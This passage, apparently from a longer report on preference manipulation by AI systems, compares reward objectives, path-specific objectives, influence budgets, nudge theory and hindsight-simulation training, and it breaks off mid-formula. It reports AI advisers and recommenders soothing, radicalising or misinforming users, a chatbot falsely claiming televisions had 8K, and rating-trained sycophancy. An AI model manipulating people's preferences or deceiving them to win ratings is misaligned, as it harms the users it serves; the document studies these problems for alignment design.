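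This standpoint can include things that a rule about payouts would miss. If Ana wanted to back a friend's business out of loyalty, or thought that regret was bad in itself, the objective can take that into account. The adviser can't improve its score by later persuading her that the friend doesn't matter or that the loss was nothing to be upset about, because the score depends on the preferences she had before the adviser acted.

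### Reward functions that change

Systems that learn by trial and error usually have a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. In the standard mathematics, this function never changes. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the cases of Bob and Alice, let the function depend on the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgement. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

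Someone then has to decide which version of the person judges each step. Let R(θ, t) be the rating that a person in state θ would give to what happens at step t. The person starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step t, and ends in state θ_H after H steps. Four possible objectives are:

- Real-time reward, where the person judges each step as it happens: the sum over t of R(θₜ, t).
- Final reward, where the person judges every step at the end: the sum over t of R(θ_H, t).
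- Initial reward, where the person as they were at the start judges every step: the sum over t of R(θ₀, t).
- Natural-shift reward, where the judge is the person as they would have been at each step if the system had done nothing: the sum over t and θ of P(θₜ = θ | no action) × R(θ, t).

Initial reward is the simplest way to judge by the preferences a person had before the AI acted. Natural-shift reward also allows for changes the person would have gone through anyway.

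Under simplifying assumptions, existing training methods resemble some of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to how recommender systems learn from clicks over time. They compare final reward to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

Bob's case shows how much the choice matters. Besides rating his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and each later one at +100, he rates each step without exposure at +10 before he changes and −100 afterwards. Over three steps, the totals are:

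| Objective | Leave Bob alone | Expose him every time |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | 30 | −300 |
| Natural-shift reward | 30 | −300 |

With real-time reward, exposing Bob scores 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but exposing him scores higher over three. With final reward, a single exposure is enough for manipulation to score higher, because it is judged by the preferences Bob has once he is a conspiracy theorist. With initial reward, each of the three exposures counts as −100, however much he comes to enjoy them.

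Maximizing real-time reward can even lead a system to change a person in a way that she opposes in every state of mind. Carroll and colleagues give an example that we can picture as a choice about pep talks. In her ordinary mood, a woman rates being left alone at 5 and a pep talk at 0. In the elated mood that follows a pep talk, she rates them at 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone by 5 points in either mood. But leaving her alone for three steps scores 15, while giving her two pep talks and then leaving her alone scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because she rates both options higher when she is elated.

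### Alice's worry

We can score Alice's case the same way. Her assistant soothed her worries instead of helping her eat well. Suppose that at the start she rates a week of healthy eating at 5 and a week of fast food at −6, which is 8 points for pleasure minus 14 because of her health. Soothing her in the first week removes the 14-point deduction from her later ratings.

Over ten weeks, healthy eating scores 50. With real-time reward, fast food scores 66 (−6 in the first week and 8 in each of the other nine), so the assistant soothes her. With initial reward, fast food scores −60, so the assistant keeps to her original request.

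This works because we assumed that Alice minded the damage to her health. If she had minded only the worry, she might have been glad to lose it, and the week of fast food without worry would have scored 8 from the start. The assistant would then be right to soothe her. With the earlier stand-ins, the designer had to guess whether Ana minded the feeling or the fact behind it. Here the person can tell the designer, if she is asked to rate complete outcomes, including how she would feel and why.

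### Lock-in

Judging by a person's initial preferences can hold them to preferences that they have dropped or would have outgrown, a problem known as lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. Initial reward then gives +100 for every exposure. If he later loses interest by chance, the system will try to draw him back in, because his new preferences don't count.

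A designer could update the record of Bob's preferences from time to time, which would help if he had changed his mind. But between updates the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, so he will probably say he still wants them.

This can happen even to a person who doesn't start with strange beliefs. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man wants while he still approves of his unhealthy thoughts. It keeps encouraging those thoughts after he would have begun to question them.

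A system can also gain by keeping people from experiences that might change their preferences. In another example, a robot and a person make soup together in a video game. The person likes serving finished soups, but doing any job makes them like that job more. If they drop an onion into the pot on their way past, they may start to enjoy handling onions and serve fewer soups. With initial reward, the robot has a reason to block their way, even if the onion would have improved the team's score.

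Fixed preferences also leave out what people learn from bad experiences. Clickbait attracts readers at first, but they eventually become disillusioned with it. A system that optimizes initial reward keeps scoring each link as the reader would have rated it at the start, so it never stops showing clickbait. Real-time reward does better if the system plans far enough ahead, because the reader's later ratings fall. Ignoring someone's later judgement protects the score from manipulation, but it also discards evidence that the system was wrong.

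Natural-shift reward can prevent some lock-in. Suppose Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and would lose interest after one step if the system did nothing. Over three steps, the objective scores the first step by a conspiracy theorist's preferences and the other two by the preferences of someone who dislikes the theories. The best plan is to show Bob the theories once and then stop, which scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. Showing them at every step scores 100 − 100 − 100 = −100.

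This objective doesn't help the clickbait reader, who would never have become disillusioned if the system had shown no clickbait. It also leaves out improvements that depend on the system's help. If a pupil would come to enjoy mathematics only because of an AI tutor, the objective scores the lessons as a pupil who never enjoyed mathematics would.

### An ambition that makes someone miserable

A system that serves someone's original preferences may still change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but if he became one, he would be unhappy and hate the life. Initial reward scores poetry by his original ambition, so the assistant pushes him into it and keeps him there even after he has lost that ambition.

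As a poet, Derek rates each step of his life at −10. The assistant would act the same way however low that rating was, even at −1,000, because the score doesn't include it. Natural-shift reward leads to the same advice, since Derek would have kept his ambition if nobody had encouraged him.

The assistant has no control incentive over Derek's state of mind. His misery is a side effect of satisfying his ambition.

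An objective of this kind can also reward the AI for making someone feel bad. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one and rates his situation at −1. If the AI frightens him about dehydration, he will aim for three units and drink two. That scores a perfect 0 by his original preferences, but Charlie now rates it at −5 because he is anxious and still missing his target.

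Both cases depend on leaving something out of the original preferences. Charlie's preferences covered how much water he drank but not whether he was frightened, and Derek's covered his career but not his happiness in it. Many people, if asked beforehand, would say they don't want to be miserable for the sake of an old ambition. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't let people directly rate a change from one state of mind to another, and suggest adding this. This addition would weaken the objection considerably, but people can't foresee every change they ought to rate.

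A designer could instead forbid the system from changing how a person's preferences would naturally develop. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only plan this rule permits is to do nothing. Requiring every version of the person to approve the plan is often just as restrictive.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues propose a more selective method, which removes only the system's reward for changing particular things. They intend it for the "delicate" parts of the world, where rewards are hard to write, either because the designer has only a vague idea of what is good or because it would be wrong to rank the possibilities, as with people's political beliefs.

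A path-specific objective counts an action's effects along some causal paths and leaves out the rest. The designer first picks a default action, such as staying silent, and works out how the delicate part of the world would develop after it. The objective then scores each possible action by its real effect on everything else, while treating the delicate part as if the system had taken the default action. If a is an action, ā the default and Z the delicate part, the score is

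U(a, with Z as it would have been after ā).

No path now runs from the decision through Z to the score, so the system has no control incentive over Z.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that earns more points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. An agent with the path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way for 1 point.

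If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent does take the short way, because it recalculates the default from the current situation. An adviser like this could respond if Ana got over a loss by herself, which reduces the risk of lock-in. But it would also treat the results of its own past influence as the new starting point.

### Which part of Ana's mind to freeze

To apply this to Ana, the designer has to specify exactly what is delicate. An obvious answer is her felt regret. Suppose the default action is to take the sure 3,000 and say nothing, which leaves her with no regret. The objective then uses zero regret for every plan, whatever happens to her money. This protects her regret from manipulation, but it also stops her regret from affecting the decision, so the adviser takes the gamble, which scores 3,200.

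Choosing another default doesn't help, because the regret that follows from any given default is the same for every plan. Instead, the designer needs to freeze Ana's sensitivity (how much regret a given loss would cause her) and let the loss itself depend on what the adviser does. If she refuses 3,000 and then loses, that counts as 3,000 of regret, even if the adviser has soothed her until she feels only 500.

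Hiding the sure sum still works, however, so the designer must also freeze what Ana knows about her options.

| What the adviser does | Regret as she feels it | Felt regret frozen | Sensitivity frozen | Sensitivity and knowledge frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Gamble, and leave her regret alone | 2,600 | 3,200 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Gamble, and soothe her after a loss | 3,100 | 3,200 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
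| Gamble, and hide the sure sum | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 2,600 |

Only the last version both recommends the sure sum and gives the AI nothing to gain from soothing Ana or hiding what she gave up. Like a forgone-outcome comparison, it deducts for the 3,000 she gave up whether or not she knows about it. But the size of the deduction comes from Ana's earlier preferences rather than a formula the designer picked.

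### Why experiments can't always measure the effect

A designer can estimate a path-specific effect from experiments for a single step, but often not for a longer plan. Suppose the adviser invests Ana's money for two years. The first year's result changes how much she has to invest in the second, which the objective should count. It also changes how she feels about money in the second year, which the objective should leave out. To score the plan, the designer has to combine the second-year returns on the wealth Ana really has with the state of mind she would have had with the wealth the default action would have given her.

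Nobody ever has both amounts of wealth at once, so no trial of any size can show the combination. Counterfactual utilities had the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues note that a designer can still calculate the combination in a simulator, or by making further assumptions about how the two courses of events are connected.

Even a poor estimate of how Z would have developed removes the control incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the system does. The system may give worse advice because of the error, but it can't raise its score by changing Z.

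### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is what would have happened without the AI's action, and all of these methods except initial reward need the designer to describe it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the designer either simulate what would happen if a trusted policy were in charge, use a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, or hold that part fixed as it is now. Simulation is the most principled option but requires a good simulator, and holding the part fixed makes sense only if it would have changed little.

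They compared the three in their simulated recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article, treating users' tastes as the delicate part. All three slowed the drift in tastes by similar amounts without noticeably reducing accuracy, and the simulated policy did slightly better than the other two. None stopped the drift, which even random recommendations cause.

Outside a simulation, it is often unclear what "no action" means, since a news feed, for instance, has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as no action, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

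The choice of baseline can change which option the AI takes. Suppose that without the AI, Ana would have gone to a human adviser who comforts clients so well that her regret after a loss would be only 800. If the designer uses that as the baseline, the gamble scores 3,200 − 0.2 × 800 = 3,040, and the AI takes it. If the baseline is Ana on her own, with a regret of 3,000, the gamble scores 3,200 − 0.2 × 3,000 = 2,600, and the AI takes the sure sum.

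Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that some influence on a person's preferences is unavoidable and set limits on it. They measure the distance between the average preferences the person would have with the system and with a baseline policy. They cap this distance at every step and also cap its sum over time, which serves as an influence budget.

For Ana, we can measure the distance by the change in how much regret she would feel after losing the gamble. The gamble outscores the sure sum only if that regret falls below 1,000, which is 2,000 less than the baseline. If the designer caps the distance at 1,500, the adviser can still comfort her, but her regret stays at 1,500 or more. The gamble then scores at most 3,200 − 0.2 × 1,500 = 2,900, which is less than the sure sum. A lasting change counts again in every period, so a budget of 6,000 would allow a change of 1,500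 to last for four periods.

This is more flexible than freezing Ana's preferences, but the formula has two gaps. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap on each step to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits only their distance from the baseline. A system could raise Ana's regret to 1,500 above the baseline in one period and lower it to 1,500 below in the next. The formula also compares averages, so a system with an even chance of pushing someone to either political extreme would leave the average unchanged and use none of its budget.

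Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the budget open and think the right baseline depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be what a human tutor would do. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences come from something harmful, such as addiction. If Ana were a compulsive gambler, the same cap would restrict an adviser trying to help her stop.

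### How fast preferences go out of date

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system closely tied to its users' past preferences will fit them less well as they and their society change. How serious this is depends on how quickly the preferences change, which varies widely. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, hunger can alter how patient someone is within hours, while broad values tend to last for years and shift between generations.

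Some of the most direct evidence comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of people's wishes for AI. In November 2023, 1,500 people wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI systems to behave. In September 2025, the researchers showed 530 of them what they had written, and 488 (92%) agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Slightly under half edited their statement, mostly making small changes. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% of people to 50%.

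Their use of AI changed far more over the same period, with the share who used language models every day rising from 5% to 32%. So most people kept their stated preferences despite a large increase in contact with AI. If people stopped endorsing their statements at a steady rate, about 4% would stop each year, and over a third would have stopped after ten years. This is a rough estimate because nobody knows whether the rate is steady.

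The 92% figure probably makes preferences look more stable than they are. People saw their old words before answering, and it is easier to agree with a reasonable statement than to write the same one again. Those who came back may also differ from those who didn't. And the statements were about how AI should behave, not how much someone would regret losing money or whether she still wanted to be a poet.

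The same study includes a test that doesn't rely on people agreeing with themselves. Kirk and colleagues trained a language model on the ratings people gave AI replies in 2023, with an adjustment for each person. In 2025, people compared first replies from four models without knowing which was which. They chose the personalised model's reply 31.8% of the time, against 22.0% for the same model without this training. A version trained on everyone's ratings without the personal adjustment was chosen 28.5% of the time.

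The old ratings were therefore still useful, but most of the benefit came from tastes that people shared. Each person's own ratings added only a small benefit, of borderline statistical significance. Individual tastes may have changed in two years or never differed much. Either explanation gives a designer little reason to rely on Ana's old ratings to serve her particular preferences.

### Influence before the snapshot

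A record of earlier preferences protects people only from influence that comes after it. If someone turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist the day before the system learns what he wants, initial reward gives +100 for each exposure, as if he had always been one.

The system can cause this if it has any part in making the record. Suppose that before investing anything, Ana's adviser asks her how upset she would be to lose the gamble. If it first mentions that most clients soon get over such losses, she may answer 500 instead of 3,000. The gamble then scores 3,100 and the adviser takes it. One leading question at the start has the same effect on the score as soothing her after every loss. In the causal diagram, a path runs from how the adviser asks the question to the recorded preference and then to the score, so a control incentive is possible again.

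Even an honest question can shape the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people were more willing to accept a medical treatment when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the numbers were equivalent. They argue that people often construct preferences while answering, so asking is a kind of intervention. Someone who has never thought about a choice between 3,000 and a gamble may have no settled preference to record.

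The record can also include tastes that make people easy to exploit. The models that Kirk and colleagues trained on people's ratings were more sycophantic than the original model, and people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic replies. A system with an objective based on those early ratings will therefore flatter people, even if it has no incentive to change what they like.

A designer can remove the system's influence by having someone else record the preferences before the system has any contact with the person. That doesn't remove the influence of other AI systems, and people whom no AI has influenced are becoming hard to find. Among the 530 people in the follow-up study, the share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% in 2023 to 2.1% by September 2025.

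## When the earlier and the later self disagree

If Ana's adviser is scored by the preferences she had before it acted, it gains nothing by changing them. That is a good reason for a designer to use her earlier preferences, but it doesn't show that they should override her later ones. A year from now, Ana will be living with the result and will know how things turned out. Her earlier self can claim only that the adviser had not yet influenced her and, sometimes, that she saw the change coming. Alice, for example, anticipated a change when she told her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food.

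The ratings alone aren't enough to decide which self to side with. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no plan is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. They point out that the influence on Bob can look desirable in a different story with the same ratings. Suppose the system exposes him to exercise classes instead of conspiracy theories. He hates the first class but comes to love the classes and would hate to give them up. Few people would call that manipulation.

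### Better off, as judged by themselves

Governments met this problem before AI designers did. A nudge changes how people encounter their options without removing any of them, as when a cafeteria lists the healthy dishes first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging in 2008, wanted it to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) spells out their test. We imagine asking the person, after the nudge, whether they are glad of it, if they had unlimited time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no irrational habits of thought. We have to ask about the nudge as well as the choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

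Whoever applies the test must decide which habits are irrational, and experts disagree. Pettigrew's examples include the pattern of choices that Allais defended and Ana shares. An adviser that treats her caution as an error will imagine a corrected Ana who thanks it for taking the gamble. Pettigrew thinks we should nearly always use the person's own view of what is rational.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three kinds of case:

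- The person already has a clear preference, and the nudge helps to satisfy it. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages.
- The person has a problem with self-control. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits after seeing graphic images on cigarette packets.
- The person would be content with more than one result, or the nudge itself creates the preference. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap, basic health plan, and she prefers it. In a parallel world it enrols her in an expensive plan, and she prefers that one.

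In the first two kinds of cases, the earlier and later selves agree, so it doesn't matter which of them we ask. Robert Sugden, who helped develop regret theory, conjectured that people seldom admit to self-control problems. When Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, 70% said they had a self-control problem, though we can't infer from that which nudges they would welcome.

Mary's case is harder because the test rules out any plan she would dislike but doesn't show which of two plans is better if she would like both. Sunstein thinks we then have to ask directly which plan is better for her, or see what well-informed people pick when they choose for themselves. A nudge can also overturn a clear preference. Jonathan enjoyed talking on the phone while driving until some vivid warnings changed his mind, and now he can't imagine why anyone does it. An adviser that talks to Ana every week has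 many chances to produce cases like these.

### When a person would endorse either life

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has had it, or if it changes what she values. Having a child may meet both conditions. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the test has no single answer for such experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. They suggest that comparing people's welfare in the two lives may settle the matter, but accept that measuring both lives on one scale may be impossible.

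The change can be gradual rather than the result of one big decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, love can transform people little by little, even though having coffee with someone new isn't itself transformative. A chatbot that someone talks to every evening might change them just as gradually, leaving no obvious moment at which to consult the earlier self.

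Pettigrew, responding to an earlier version of Paul and Sunstein's paper, shows that nudges that should fail the test can also pass it. Suppose a woman prefers to stay child-free, but the government nudges her into adopting. She bonds with the child and is now very glad of the nudge, so it passes. Pettigrew's shorter account, *Nudging for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), adds that she might be just as glad if the government had used subliminal messages or emotional blackmail.

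A case based on the work of the philosopher Elizabeth Harman shows why being glad of a choice afterwards is weak evidence that it was right. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she conceives now, she will love her child, won't wish for a different one, and so will be glad she didn't wait. But her later gladness doesn't give her a good reason not to wait.

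The obvious repair is to ask the person both before and after. This blocks the adoption nudge, because the woman objects beforehand, and it also blocks a nudge that hurries Deborah. But it fails for a second prospective parent Pettigrew describes. She slightly prefers having a child both before and after adopting, yet becoming a parent makes her value her life far less, whether with a child or without one.

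| | Value of a child-free life | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If either woman stays child-free, she keeps the values she started with. Without a child, the unhappy parent would therefore have a life she values at 120, with slight regret about not having one. The nudge gives her a life she values at 12, and her earlier and later selves both approve of it.

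### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves at different times, with the present self choosing on behalf of the whole group. Each self in a life places a value on that whole life, and the life's "global utility" is the weighted sum of these values. A nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after.

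Suppose a woman gives her present self three times the weight of her future self. For the happy parent, adopting is then worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 beforehand, compared with 12 for staying child-free. Afterwards, with three quarters of the weight on the parent, adopting is worth ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 128 = 98. Both values exceed 12, so the nudge is legitimate. For the unhappy parent, adopting is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 beforehand, less than the 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge is not legitimate.

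Pettigrew thinks the person deciding owes each of her selves some weight, unless that self's values are morally abhorrent. She may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to a future self whom the decision will greatly affect. She can give less to a future self she barely recognises.

The weights a person gives her earlier and later selves may be hard for someone else to discover. Pettigrew suggests inferring them from what people say and from their past choices. Governments already need something like these weights, because nudging someone to raise her pension contribution from £140 to £200 a month is legitimate only if she gives her retired self enough weight.

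Many people have never set any weights. For them, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only with strong evidence that the weights they would set, both before and after the nudge, would favour it. Without that limit, governments could shape their citizens' goals. Pettigrew thinks this danger is a better objection than the loss of autonomy, because the nudged parent may sincerely endorse her new goals even after reflecting on where they came from. The objection also applies to anyone with great power over a person's life, which could include the developer of a widely used AI system.

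The proposal gives sensible answers about the two parents, but it is risky when a system can control how strongly the later self feels. The happy parent's future self is so enthusiastic that a weight of only one thirtieth lets her tip the decision. For Bob, three exposures to conspiracy theories score −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his later ones, while leaving him alone scores 30. With the same weights as before, exposing him is worth −225 + 75 = −150 beforehand, so the system isn't allowed to do it. But if it could make him fanatical enough to rate each exposure at 500, the plan would be worth −225 + 375 = 150 and would pass. Bob could prevent this by giving that later self less than 18% of the weight, but the plan would pass again if the system could make him even more fanatical.

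Weighing can even override a preference that all the selves share. The woman who received pep talks preferred being left alone in both moods, but she rated everything 20 points higher when elated. Her ordinary self gives a total of 5 to two pep talks followed by being left alone, and her elated self gives the same sequence 65. The weighted value is ¾ × 5 + ¼ × 65 = 20, against 15 for leaving her alone throughout. Choosing the pep talks may be right if she really is better off elated, but not if she only rates more generously in that mood, and we can't tell which is true from her ratings.

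### Asking every self

Carroll and colleagues considered a requirement that avoids comparing one self's numbers with another's. A plan is "unambiguously desirable" if every state of mind θ that the person could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(no action) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total rating when the person in state θ judges every step. If several plans pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Bob's original self can now veto the conspiracy theories however fanatical his later self would be.

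The same veto blocks changes that most people would welcome. Suppose a pupil dislikes mathematics, rating each lesson at −1 and a week without one at 0. After a single lesson, she would change her mind and rate each lesson at 10.

| Plan for three weeks | Judged by the reluctant pupil | Judged by the keen pupil |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 0 | 0 |
| One lesson | −1 | 10 |
| Three lessons | −3 | 30 |

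The reluctant pupil gives any plan that includes a lesson a rating below 0, so the tutor is only allowed to do nothing. This would still be true if the keen pupil rated each lesson at 1,000.

Selves who will never exist also get a veto. Suppose the system could show Bob accurate news, which he would rate at 12, slightly better than the 10 he gives to no action. As a conspiracy theorist, he would rate the news at −150 and no action at −100. Bob would become a conspiracy theorist only if the system made him one, but because it could, this imaginary Bob counts and blocks the news. Giving a system more ways to change people therefore reduces what it is allowed to do for them. A designer could count only the selves that would exist under the plan or under no action, which would allow the news and still block the conspiracy theories. This wouldn't help the pupil, because the pupil's reluctant self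 does exist and would keep its veto.

The requirement doesn't reliably make a system cautious either. The unhappy parent's selves all prefer adopting, by 128 to 120 and by 12 to 8, so a system could push her into the life she would value at 12 while meeting the requirement.

Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing may often be the only plan that passes, and say that designers should then consider whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran think this makes alignment trivial. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within several constraints. One is that the person at the end must not be too dissatisfied with how things went. Bob the conspiracy theorist would easily satisfy that constraint, so the other constraints would have to prevent his conversion. These include the influence budget and a limit on conflict between a person's short-term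 wants and deeper values.

### Judging in hindsight

As Bob's case showed, letting the final self judge everything rewards a system for changing that self. But people also learn from what happens to them. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ratings collected during a conversation can mislead when the consequences arrive later. A good method would keep what the later self has learned without rewarding the system for changing what the person wants.

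Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, attempt part of this with chatbots that advise shoppers. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. If she rates the chatbot before the television arrives, her rating depends on what she expects, and the chatbot can influence that. One model that they trained on such ratings told a shopper that two televisions had 8K when neither did. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has four steps:

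1. The chatbot answers a shopper's questions, and the shopper decides what to buy.
2. A second model simulates what happens next, such as the shopper finding out that the television lacks 8K.
3. An evaluator sees this outcome and then judges the conversation.
4. Training makes the chatbot's replies more like those in the conversations that the evaluator preferred.

The simulated result of buying a given television doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about it, so a false description no longer improves the rating. This can remove the incentive to deceive even if the simulation is inaccurate.

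In the training experiments, a language model played both the shopper and the evaluator. The researchers scored a purchase at −1 if it failed the shopper's requirement and no purchase at 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. These are their results for a small model, Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

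| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | Actual value to the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by a much larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The model trained on immediate feedback earned nearly perfect ratings but left shoppers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Even the weak simulator made the average value positive. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

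The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two trained versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers used these returns to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
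| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were too similar to separate them, but their second ratings clearly differed. The benefit also extended beyond shopping. On tests of false statements, the hindsight version averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 44% before this training and 43% after training on immediate feedback. Its tendency to adapt answers to users' preferences hardly changed.

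People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot had talked them out of a product that suited them, they never found out, like Ana when she takes the sure sum and doesn't see the draw. A chatbot trained on such ratings could still score better by discouraging people from buying.

### Informed by the consequences, but not shaped by the system

Hindsight works only if the later judgement reflects the consequences and the system hasn't shaped it in other ways. If the adviser never tells Ana that she could have had 3,000, her later judgement is uninformed. If it tells her only after talking her out of minding, her judgement is informed, but the adviser has shaped it.

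Liang and colleagues' method protects people's predictions but not their values, because the shopper's preferences never change in their mathematical model, and in the study with real people the researchers told participants which features to look for. If a chatbot convinced a shopper that 8K doesn't matter, she would be pleased with the wrong television even in hindsight, just as Bob approves while knowing exactly what the system showed him.

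Smaller influences can also matter. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that priming people with different beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities changed which behaviour they preferred. So showing someone the results isn't enough if the system has also influenced how she interprets them.

One way to meet both conditions is to show people simulated consequences before the system has influenced them. Before Ana's adviser does anything, someone else could show her several ways the gamble might turn out, including a loss after refusing 3,000, and ask which plan she would want. Her answer would combine her earlier values with some of her later knowledge. This should work well for money and televisions but badly for parenthood, because she can't learn from a simulation what it is like to love a particular child.

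When a person's later judgement differs from their earlier one, we have to ask what caused the change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes of preference, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it should perhaps ignore. If people answer differently because they have now considered all the information, their later answers deserve more weight. But to apply this distinction, we need to know why each person changed their answer, and the ratings don't record that.

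### Education, therapy and addiction

In some settings, the purpose is to change people. Kanwal and Tran note that schools deliberately teach values such as fairness and tolerance, and that public health campaigns try to change people's desire to smoke. A rule that always gives priority to the earlier self would forbid much of this.

The reluctant pupil has hardly tried mathematics, so her earlier judgement is weak evidence. Requiring every self's approval rules out the lessons, and so does requiring her approval both before and after. Pettigrew's weights allow them, because each lesson is worth ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × 10 = 1.75 beforehand and more afterwards. Her judgement in hindsight also favours the lessons, but the tutor has shaped that judgement, as a good teacher should. Her enthusiasm is therefore better evidence if she can also solve problems she couldn't before, because a tutor can't give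 her that ability through flattery.

The benefits of education also take a long time to appear, so a pupil who rates her tutor at the end of term has seen very little of what the lessons will do for her. Liang and colleagues prove that judging two plans after N steps can misstate the difference between them by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, the error can be up to 31% of the largest possible difference after 10 steps, and less than 0.5% after 50.

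People who seek therapy usually want to change, so their earlier selves often support it. But they might endorse more than one result. A chatbot could help a lonely man make friends, or it could become his main source of support, and he might be grateful either way. We couldn't tell which had happened from his request for help or his later gratitude. We would learn more by asking him after some time away from the chatbot, with a record of how often he had seen other people.

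With addiction, the result depends on which earlier self we consult. Ted wants to give up smoking when he thinks about it calmly, but not during a craving. If a craving counts as one of his reachable states of mind, requiring every self to approve blocks any help with quitting. Judging by his calm preferences allows the help, and so does judging in hindsight.

A compulsive gambler who doesn't want to stop is harder to help. Suppose she values a life of gambling at 10 and a life without it at 2, but would value the life without it at 20 once she had stopped. With three quarters of the weight on her present self, stopping is worth ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 20 = 6.5, which is less than 10, so under Pettigrew's test the system may not nudge her to stop. It could do so only if her future self had over 44% of the weight. Kanwal and Tran point out that medical ethics treats preferences that come from illness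 or coercion as less than fully autonomous, which would justify giving her present self less weight. But if a system may decide whose preferences are unhealthy, it can use the same argument to dismiss anyone who objects to its influence, so someone else has to make the diagnosis.

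## The case for keeping feelings in the objective

Scoring Ana's adviser by a stand-in for her feelings removes its reason to soothe her, but it also makes the score the same whether she ends up calm or miserable. Critics can object in two ways, because feelings can have two roles in an objective. They can be part of how a person judges a plan, as when Ana hears what the adviser intends and hates it, or part of the plan's result, as when she lies awake after a loss. A designer can protect feelings about a plan from manipulation much more easily than feelings that result from it.

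### Feelings as the judge

Aliman and Kester (2019) argue in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* that utility functions defined only over outcomes invite "perverse instantiation", or reaching a stated goal in a way that nobody wanted. An AI with the goal of making people smile could paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. Even with a better goal, such as that everyone should flourish, an AI could secretly kill people until the few who remained were all flourishing.

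Proponents of keeping feelings in the objective blame their omission on a mistake they call the perspectival fallacy. The people who write the objective function rank outcomes as remote observers would and leave out how the plan makes them feel now. Most people would hate a plan that involved secretly killing people, but the function includes only the well-being of those alive at the end. The route to an outcome matters too. Someone might prefer a world of 10 billion very happy people to one of 10 trillion people whose lives are barely acceptable. If the 10 trillion already exist, though, getting to the smaller world could involve a genocide.

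Their formula, from *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, therefore scores a whole transition, from a situation s through an action a to a result s′, as a particular person x sees it:

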